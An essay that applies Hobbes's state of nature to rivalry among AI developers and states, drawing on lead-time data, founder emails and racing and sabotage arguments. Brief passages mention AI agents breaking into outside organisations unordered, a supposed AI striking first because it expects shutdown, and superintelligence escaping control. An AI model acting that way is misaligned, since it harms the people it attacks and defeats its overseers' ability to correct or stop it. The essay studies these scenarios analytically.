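Even an indivisible prize would not be enough to create a state of nature. Only one candidate can become president, for example, but an election usually settles who it will be. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people should draw lots for things they can neither divide nor use in common. No developer would agree to a lottery, but a government could attach conditions to the winner's position, such as requiring it to let competitors use its models on fair terms.

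How long leads last would show whether the prize is indivisible. Investigators would need to measure how long the next developer takes to match each new ability, over several generations of models built largely by AI. If that delay kept growing even though the followers had similar numbers of chips, the advantage would be compounding. If it stayed at a few months or shrank, several developers could go on sharing the frontier. Because a company can use a model privately for months before releasing it, evaluators inside the companies would have to record when each model came into use rather than rely on release dates.

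A leader whose models fall behind may also lose customers and money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from about 140 per cent in the spring of 2026 to about 45 per cent in the summer. thezvi attributes this partly to users who disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A lead is hard to keep when customers can switch so easily, although a developer whose AI did most of its research might depend less on customers.

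## Whether developers are roughly equal and mutually vulnerable

Hobbes considers people in the state of nature equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy". Developers' equality in his sense therefore depends on their ability to seriously harm each other, not on the quality of their models. A developer with much worse models would be the leader's equal if it could ruin the leader by theft or by combining with other companies.

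Whether developers are equally capable still matters, because Hobbes argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of achieving their ends. A developer with no hope of catching up has less reason to fight for first place.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 took first place in March 2023 and, by Epoch AI's count, held it for 352 days. By June 2026, another 17 models had held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

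This count is of individual models, and companies have led for longer. When o1 took first place, it replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, so OpenAI led for just over six months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March 2025. OpenAI also led Epoch's scores from April to November 2025, with several models in succession. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place since GPT-4's release.

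Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. This near tie is better evidence of parity than the number of changes of leader. Other American companies were further behind. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored about the same as OpenAI's best model of the previous December. A test version of xAI's Grok 4.3, also from April, scored slightly below GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Newer models have followed, so these gaps may have changed.

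### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. This estimate favors the open-weight models, because Epoch treats one as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

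Even this estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves.

Hacking ability matters more to Hobbes's argument than general ability, because it affects what a weak party could do in secret. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found in the summer of 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests included 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks.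 The longest attack reported would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

The gap may not keep shrinking, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026. In July, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times.

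Developers' own tests can give a different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, scored its GLM-5.3 above Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the same model six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of several cyber tests.

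A developer half a year behind the leader can still hope to compete. Its next model can match what customers were happy to pay for a few months earlier, but the developer can't expect to take the lead unless it improves faster than the leader.

### Chips and money

Developers are much less equal in what they own. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

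A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can partly make up for the gap. It can copy published ideas, as several companies did when they built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. It can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, called distillation, which Epoch AI thinks might reduce the computing power it needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. But richer companies can copy ideas too, and a new training run may take three months, during which the leader also improves.

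Owning the most chips has not put a company in the lead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon and Microsoft could harm Anthropic more by withdrawing chips than most rival developers could by building a better model. This resembles Hoekstra's point that someone weaker in one respect may be stronger in another.

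### What a weaker rival could do to a leader

The closest match to Hobbes's secret machination is stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters). A thief who copied them would have the finished model without paying to develop it. In a 2024 report for RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They thought no company could yet withstand a determined operation by the most capable states, and that a company would need help from national security agencies to do so.

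Developers have survived smaller losses. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers, and Meta later released its successors openly. In early 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French developer's older models. Google remained a leading developer after Linwei Ding, one of its engineers, stole confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies. An American jury convicted him in January 2026.

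None of these thefts involved the best model of the day, so they are limited evidence. But stealing weights would probably seldom be fatal to the developer, which still has its own copy and can continue to sell and improve the model. A small rival may lack the chips to serve many customers with the stolen model, which will also be out of date within months. Theft would be most serious if a large state, or another thief with plenty of chips, stole a model capable of doing AI research.

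Attacks are also becoming cheaper. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A developer that is half a year behind in building models may therefore still break into a careless company's systems. However, the leader can use its better models to find and repair its own flaws first.

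Distillation harms the leader more slowly than theft does, and it may transfer some abilities poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that poor transfer could explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest cyber tasks.

Giving away a comparable model might do more damage, because a leader's customers could then leave all at once. When DeepSeek released its R1 model freely in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's revenue comes from. Open models can also threaten a leader by costing less. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude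 Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. A leader can survive this competition as long as customers will pay extra for the newest abilities.

A leading developer can collapse very quickly if its staff leave, as OpenAI nearly did in November 2023. After its board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Had they left, OpenAI would have kept its models but lost nearly everyone who knew how to improve them. The board reinstated Altman within days. A dispute inside the company caused this crisis, and a rival cannot easily start such a dispute. Rivals usually recruit only a few people at a time, and small ones struggle to compete on pay. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's yearly pay at around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

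Hobbes's other method by which the weak can overcome the strong is confederacy. In February 2025 xAI and a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit organisation that controlled OpenAI. The bidders might have taken over a stronger rival, but OpenAI's board refused, and they could not force it to sell. An agreement among the big cloud companies to stop renting chips to one developer would be far more dangerous to that developer. But these companies have invested heavily in the leading developers, and American antitrust law can treat such an agreement as an illegal boycott.

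### Companies that fell behind

Google's history suggests that a rich company can fall behind and recover, so a small loss of ground to a rival need not be a mortal threat. ChatGPT caught Google unprepared in late 2022, but Google's models took first place on Epoch's index in March 2025 and again that November. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that Google has since failed to keep pace with the front-runners, citing an informal survey in which fewer than one per cent of respondents preferred its Gemini model for coding, but cautions against dismissing the company because it still has enormous profits, chips and skilled staff. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users in 2025, but a year later the company was back within about four months of the lead.

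Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, but its chatbot never earned much money. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Investors got money back, but Inflection stopped competing at the frontier and turned to business customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed than Google because they lack its other income and depend on outside money and rented chips. But the rivals best able to ruin either company are mostly large ones that supply it or own part of it. Although a small developer can reduce a leader's income and shorten its lead, it has no known way to reliably destroy the leader. Developers are therefore a poor match for the equality Hobbes describes, even where their models are nearly as good as one another's. In this respect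 they are more like Bull's states, which are unequally vulnerable.

### Why a secure leader would weaken the argument

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a person with "power irresistible" could have ruled and defended everyone else at his own discretion, so people would have had no need to set up a sovereign by agreement. Equality is therefore why nobody in the state of nature can end the war alone.

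A developer with a secure lead would have little to fear from waiting, so it would not need to move against its rivals first. Weaker developers would expect to lose a fight and might accept terms instead. Companies already do something like this when they give up building frontier models and sell a stronger developer's product, or let that developer hire their staff.

A developer's lead makes conflict less likely only if the leader is secure and the others know it. A developer that is ahead but could soon lose its weights or its chips still has reason to be afraid. Rivals may also act when they see that a leader is about to become unbeatable, so a growing lead could make conflict more likely at first.

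### Automated research

AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a leader. In the earlier example of two developers six months apart, both doubled their pace once their AI took over the research, and the follower stayed six months behind. But AI needs chips to do research, so a developer with few chips would gain less. If the follower has few chips, its pace might rise only from 1 unit a month to 1.2. The leader is at 112 units when the follower reaches 100, and the follower then needs ten more months to reach 112. By 124 units it is 14 months behind, and its lag continues to grow.

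Epoch AI considers this possible even if the gap in computing power stays the same. This would end rough equality between companies with many chips and those with few, though two or three rich developers might still be evenly matched.

Automating research would also change what weaker developers can do to the leader. A leader whose models did most of the research would depend less on its staff, so losing them to rivals would hurt it less. It might also keep its best model private, which would stop rivals from copying the model's answers. But stealing the model's weights would become much more valuable, because the thief would get the system that does the leader's research as well as its product.

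Outsiders can measure some of this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a study of the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contributors completed very demanding tasks on about 2 per cent of working days in the spring of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. The rise suggests that AI is helping them, but the study covers only one project and does not show whether OpenAI is gaining more than its rivals.

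Researchers could learn more by comparing how long each follower takes to match new abilities with how much computing power it devotes to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing power five leading developers use for research, training and running models. If only the companies with few chips fell further behind, unequal resources would be the likely cause. If one developer pulled away from rivals with as many chips, rough equality would be ending among the best-resourced developers too.

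Test scores would still not show whether that developer was safe. Finding out would require having skilled attackers try, with the developer's permission, to steal its weights, and working out how long it could operate if its largest chip supplier cut it off.

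## Fear of death, fear of falling behind, and striking first

A leading AI developer and the rivals behind it may be afraid even if they are hard to destroy. Whether this makes them like people in Hobbes's state of nature depends on what they fear, because his argument needs a fear that drives people to attack first and also makes them willing to accept a ruler who would end the danger.

Fear of violent death drives distrustful people to strike first, but it also heads Hobbes's list of the passions that incline people to peace. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he writes that fear of oppression likewise disposes a person "to anticipate or to seek aid by society", because there is no other way to secure one's life and liberty.

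People who build AI have at least three fears that might play the role that fear of death plays in Hobbes. Their company may fail, a rival may use AI to dominate everyone else, or the technology itself may kill them.

### Losing to a competitor

A company ends in bankruptcy or a takeover, and its staff and assets go elsewhere. Elon Musk's history with OpenAI shows that a founder can compete again after a defeat. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that Musk told his fellow founders in January 2018 that they were on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and that he resigned as co-chair the next month. Five years later he started xAI to compete with OpenAI.

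In December 2018 Musk said OpenAI had zero chance of mattering beside Google unless its work and resources changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI later raised billions, so its success does not prove him wrong. But it recovered from a position that one of its founders thought hopeless, which shows that falling behind, unlike a violent death, can be reversed.

Fear of commercial defeat is strong enough to make developers race, but it gives them little reason to submit to an authority. Hobbes's people obey a ruler because he protects them from what they fear most, violent death. A regulator that limited the speed of AI development would not protect developers from bankruptcy, and a government could remove that danger only by ending competition.

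Companies that are behind have even less reason to submit. Hobbes says that needy, bold people who are unhappy with their condition tend to prolong the causes of war, because they see no better hope of mending a bad game than "causing a new shuffle". A developer in fifth place may see a limit on everyone's speed as a guarantee that it will stay fifth.

### Fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Fear of domination is closer to what Hobbes had in mind, and OpenAI's founders expressed it in their early emails. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI led to the release of many of these emails, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects. When the emails begin, in 2015, the founders worried most about Google, which had bought DeepMind, the British laboratory run by Demis Hassabis, the year before.

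On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, a reference to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The technology would belong to the world. Musk grew more alarmed over time. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, that would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

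This is a documented case of anticipation. The founders distrusted what Google might do with so much power, saw no way to stop the technology, and decided to try to build it first, though in these emails they do not claim that Google had threatened anyone. Musk also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is prudent for one company, but if every company follows it, they will all see more danger than there is.

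The founders also sought aid from others, as Hobbes would expect. Altman said the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and Musk promised to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors did not provide. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, argued in a draft answer for *Wired* that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which is a balance of power rather than a common power.

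By September 2017 the founders had begun to fear Musk, a fellow founder. They were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it at first, though he said this would change quickly. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied by email that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the same email asked whether Altman had political goals. Musk broke off the talks.

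Hobbes's people accept an absolute ruler because they fear one another more than they fear him, whereas OpenAI's founders wanted to keep anyone from gaining absolute control. The founders' fear led them to race and to form an alliance. It might also lead people like them to support a treaty or law that stopped any one party from dominating, but they would be wary of an authority strong enough to enforce it.

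These emails should be treated with some caution as evidence, because OpenAI chose many of them for publication while Musk was suing it, and blacked out some passages. Readers also disagree about the founders' motives. One commenter on the original forum post, *OpenAI Email Archives*, argues that Musk would have found some fault with whoever was ahead, because people like him want to do the most important work themselves. If so, he was closer to a dominator than to a moderate. Another blames the founders for intensifying a race in which DeepMind had no real competition. Whatever their motives, the founders feared that one company would win and responded by starting a competitor.

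### "Power after power"

In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI. It had to have the best AI results every year, go from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The founders had set up a non-profit so they would not have to earn a financial return. In March 2019 they announced a company with capped profits, because they could not otherwise raise the billions they thought they needed.

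In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He says a person content with moderate power may still seek more, without greed or hope of greater pleasure, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2017. It had good researchers and good results, but both would have lost much of their value if Google had been able to run far larger experiments.

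Hobbes's passage on the desire for power fits AI developers well, but it is poor evidence that they live in a state of nature. He finds the same desire in kings, who secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad, and in people who live under a government. Whether people are in a state of nature depends on how they can satisfy that desire, and OpenAI got its chips by raising money and signing contracts.

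### A danger that both sides share

When Musk warned in January 2018 that Google was winning, Brockman replied that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would not destroy the world in a close race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would risk destroying the world rather than lose.

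Fear of death from AI changes Hobbes's argument, because the danger comes from the product and not from a rival's attack. In the state of nature, killing a dangerous neighbour removes the danger from that neighbour, but a developer that builds a dangerous system before its rival does only replaces the rival's chance of making a fatal mistake with its own. By itself, this fear gives everyone a reason to stop, and a strong reason to accept an authority that could make them do so.

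Fear of death becomes a reason to race when people also distrust their rivals. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military supremacy. The US government considers these outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about national survival, it goes ahead, because 10 is less than 20. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese system to 5 per cent, or if evidence showed that the risk of losing control was 25 per cent.

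The example depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. Suppose Chinese supremacy were the only danger in holding back, and it were a third as bad as extinction. The 20 per cent chance would then be as bad as a less than 7 per cent chance of extinction, and the United States would do better to wait. The physicist Arthur Compton took a stronger view when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Hobbes leans the same way, since he expects defeated people to submit to stay alive.

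People and AI systems might one day face Hobbes's problem with each other. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people could fear that an AI was gaining an advantage over them, while the AI expected people to try to shut it down. Each might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. If such systems are built, this conflict would be closer to the state of nature than any current rivalry between two companies, because each side could destroy the other.

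### When developers disagree about the danger

People in the state of nature can easily see that their neighbours could kill them, whereas experts disagree about the danger from AI. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, while most thought it less likely.

When developers disagree, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five developers independently assess a system that is too dangerous to run, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five refuse to run it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 per cent, even though none of them is reckless.

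A common power over AI would have to judge which systems are dangerous as well as enforce its decisions. Hobbes gives his sovereign a similar task, because private judgement leaves disputes unsettled. But a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would see such an authority as an obstacle rather than protection. Fear of dangerous AI inclines only the developers who feel it towards peace, and they may be the ones who least need restraining.

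### First strikes between companies

In chapter 11 Hobbes says that people who compete for riches or power try "to kill, subdue, supplant, or repel the other" to get what they want. The law forbids companies to kill their competitors but often lets them supplant or repel them. A company's nearest equivalents to a first strike are releasing a product early, buying a rival, and hiring away a rival's staff.

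OpenAI expected an attack of this kind on the day it launched. On 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, and that it seemed to be planning "to go to war over this". OpenAI acted on this rumour. According to an email from Brockman in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, it raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and asked for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers. The researchers could have chosen either employer, and the competition for them raised their pay.

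Buying a rival is closer to conquest, because the rival stops being independent. In early 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI become part of his car company, Tesla, with an initial budget of a billion dollars. OpenAI says its team did not want to work there, and the proposal went no further. But a buyer needs a willing seller, and competition authorities can still block the sale.

Releasing a product early takes customers from a rival but does not stop it from competing. The rival can try the product, learn what is possible and respond with a better one. People in the state of nature attack first because a victim who survives may strike back. An early release always leaves the rival able to respond, and gives it a reason to hurry. Secretly corrupting a competitor's training run would be much more like violence, but it is a crime that the victim could report to the police.

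### The Manhattan trap

Striking first is a more serious question for states, because a government has no police to call when another government attacks it. Some American strategists want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

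Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions that make people want to race. These are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat other great powers despite their nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then show that, if these assumptions hold, a state would have to get past three further dangers.

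- War with a rival. If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but that is unlikely to work on such a scale. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.
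- Loss of control. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped. To give one state such an advantage, AI would have to improve too quickly for others to respond, which would also leave its builders little time to learn how to control it.
- Tyranny at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

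They also identify a dilemma about secrecy. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the United States gains little from its effort. If they cannot steal it, China has more reason to attack.

The argument is strong against anyone who expects a decisive advantage and thinks the race is safe, but it does not show that a state should hold back whatever its rival does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state still does better to race if its rival races, so its choice depends on how far the two states trust each other. The payoffs also treat holding back alone as only slightly worse than both states racing. Someone who expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy may disagree.

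A decisive advantage from AI is doubtful. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

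Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin from the same fear but expect it to produce a standoff. They argue that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the project succeeded or got out of control. A state that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

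They describe a series of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to tamper secretly with the training data or the model, as the Stuxnet computer worm did with Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building the data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

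Sabotage fits Hobbes's idea of anticipation better than racing does, because it removes the feared weapon without building another. But a standoff of this kind would still be war by his definition. It works only if each side knows that the other is ready to attack, and Hobbes counts a known readiness to fight as war, even when nobody is fighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that this standoff already exists, but the public evidence is thin. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and no government has openly attacked one to stop a bid for superintelligence. Rivals may have attacked one secretly, or they may not see these projects as bids for dominance.

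### Detection and escalation

To deter a project, a rival has to notice it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would let a spy into most companies. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was obeying the agreed limits, though they call this idea speculative. Rendall and colleagues say better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and there would then be no large data centre to watch.

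Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. Their disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also weakens the threat of war that is supposed to deter a bid for dominance.

Secret sabotage may also fail to deter its victim. The results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so the victim may blame an ordinary fault and try again. An open attack makes the threat clear but invites retaliation. Victims might also blame the wrong party. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations without anyone ordering them to, and a government that found such an agent in its best data centre might mistake it for a foreign attack.

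The other main objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival's project will ruin it, and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. Sabotage then lowers the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points. If war would be just as ruinous, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a war is below 10 per cent. If the government cannot tell this project from nine harmless ones, any one target has only a 2 per cent chance of ruining it, and the chance of war would have to be below 1 per cent.

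Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were plainly improving itself very fast, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war. One side might also enter it without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems.

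Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The race could lead to war, the United States could lose it, and everyone could lose control of AI. Sabotage is a remedy for the last two dangers only if it does not lead to war.

### What would show that moving first pays

A company would benefit from moving first if releasing a model early or hiring away a rival's staff gave it an advantage that lasted after the rival responded. Most evidence so far suggests that such advantages don't last. Since GPT-4, a model has typically held first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, and Google recovered after ChatGPT surprised it.

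A state that wants to build superintelligence first would need evidence that AI will advance faster than rivals can copy or sabotage it, that the resulting system could defeat nuclear forces, and that its builders could control it. Evidence of very fast progress alone would support the first of these claims but weaken the last, because such progress would also make loss of control more likely.

The best evidence in favour of sabotage would be an attack that delayed a large AI project by much longer than the attacker needed to make itself safe, and that did not lead to retaliation. Stuxnet is the nearest precedent, and Iran went on enriching uranium after it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to strike, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have not fought a nuclear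 war. But China's first bomb did not give it a decisive advantage over the United States, so the case is little evidence about the effects of holding back when a rival is about to gain one.

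## Rivalry for reputation and for being first

Two developers with all the chips they want and no fear of each other might still race because each wants to be the one that builds the most powerful AI. Hobbes's third cause of quarrel, glory, covers motives like this. It includes both the wish to be valued by others and the joy of imagining one's own power and ability, which he calls glorying.

### Quarrels over "a word, a smile, a different opinion"

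Hobbes writes in *De Cive* that glory consists in standing above others, so if everyone has it, nobody has it. In the earlier *The Elements of Law*, he compares life to a race with "no other garland, but being foremost". The race has no finishing line where the winner can rest. Runners are happy as long as they keep overtaking the person in front, and miserable when others keep overtaking them.

In *The Natural Laws of Good Manners*, Mark (2018) distinguishes two ways in which glory causes conflict in Hobbes. People compete to be recognised as better than others, and they react violently to insults. A person with no wish to be first may still hit back when someone treats him as a fool, although most interpreters see the reaction to insults as part of the competition.

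*Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* (2020) argues that Hobbes saw disagreement as the universal cause of war, because proud people take it as a sign of contempt. Hobbes says in *De Cive* that no wars are fought as fiercely as those between sects of one religion or factions of one state. OpenAI and Anthropic are a little like two such sects. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the leaders of both companies believe that AI will be enormously powerful and could be very dangerous, but they disagree about whom the world can trust to build it.

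In the same chapter, Hobbes says that people most often want to hurt each other because they want the same thing. Glory may therefore cause the bitterest quarrels but not most of them.

### Whether reputation is a means or an end

Pomona College prefers the reading that people defend their reputation because being known as powerful attracts allies. Piirimäe adds that being undervalued is dangerous, since others are more likely to attack someone who looks weak. On this reading, ordinary glory-seeking is a kind of self-defence. It also keeps people roughly equal, because nobody lets a stronger neighbour dominate him without a fight.

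Piirimäe thinks glory becomes irrational, or vain, when it no longer makes a person safer. Some people boast of abilities they have never shown and back away when danger comes. Others enjoy conquest so much that they risk their lives for it, like the dominators in game-theoretic models.

Other passages suggest that people want admiration for its own sake. Hobbes writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that man's joy consists in comparing himself with others, so he "can relish nothing but what is eminent". His best example is duels, which he says in chapter 10 are honourable although illegal. He adds that many duellists fight because they fear disgrace. These men live under a government and risk death to avoid looking like cowards, so their concern for reputation does not make them safer.

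A reputation for the best models brings a developer customers, investors and recruits. If the developer wants the reputation for those benefits, its motive is gain. Glory is needed to explain a developer's behavior only when it gives up money or safety for reputation and can't expect to get as much back.

### Altman and Amodei

Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* reports that Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI over "power and credit" as well as safety. Amodei has since compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies, and the legal battle between Sam Altman and Elon Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. In February 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the heads of several technology companies joined hands and raised them for a photograph in New Delhi, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, touched elbows instead.

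The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises the same investigation. It adds that Amodei often felt overlooked at OpenAI, for example when colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. It also says there is plenty of evidence that the disagreement about safety was real.

The two companies have raced to be first in business as well. According to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah, Altman heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered his staff to rush out a competing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. In June 2026, Anthropic began the process of going public a week before OpenAI did. Both companies saw listing first as a way to influence how investors valued them and to establish their chief executive as the leading voice of AI.

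Most of this conduct has commercial benefits. Releasing a product early wins users, and going public early may bring a better share price. Insults can also be useful, since Anthropic's internal brand strategy presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran advertisements that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot, without naming OpenAI. Altman, who had customers to keep, publicly called the advertisements dishonest.

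The feud would be better evidence of glory if it stopped the companies from doing something both needed. Mint's *How the OpenAI-Anthropic feud could warp the future of AI* claims that the feud threatens agreement on safety practices. It quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who wanted AI companies to stand together against state interference and feared that the quarrel over the Pentagon had made them less likely to do so. But OpenAI won Pentagon work while Anthropic lost it, so gain, rather than glory, could explain the failure to stand together. Later in 2026, the heads of both companies asked for stricter rules, which suggests that their dislike of each other has limits.

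### Hostile witnesses

Nobody can observe vanity directly. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes warns that if we judge people's intentions from their actions without comparing them with our own and allowing for circumstances, we "decipher without a key" and trust too much or too little.

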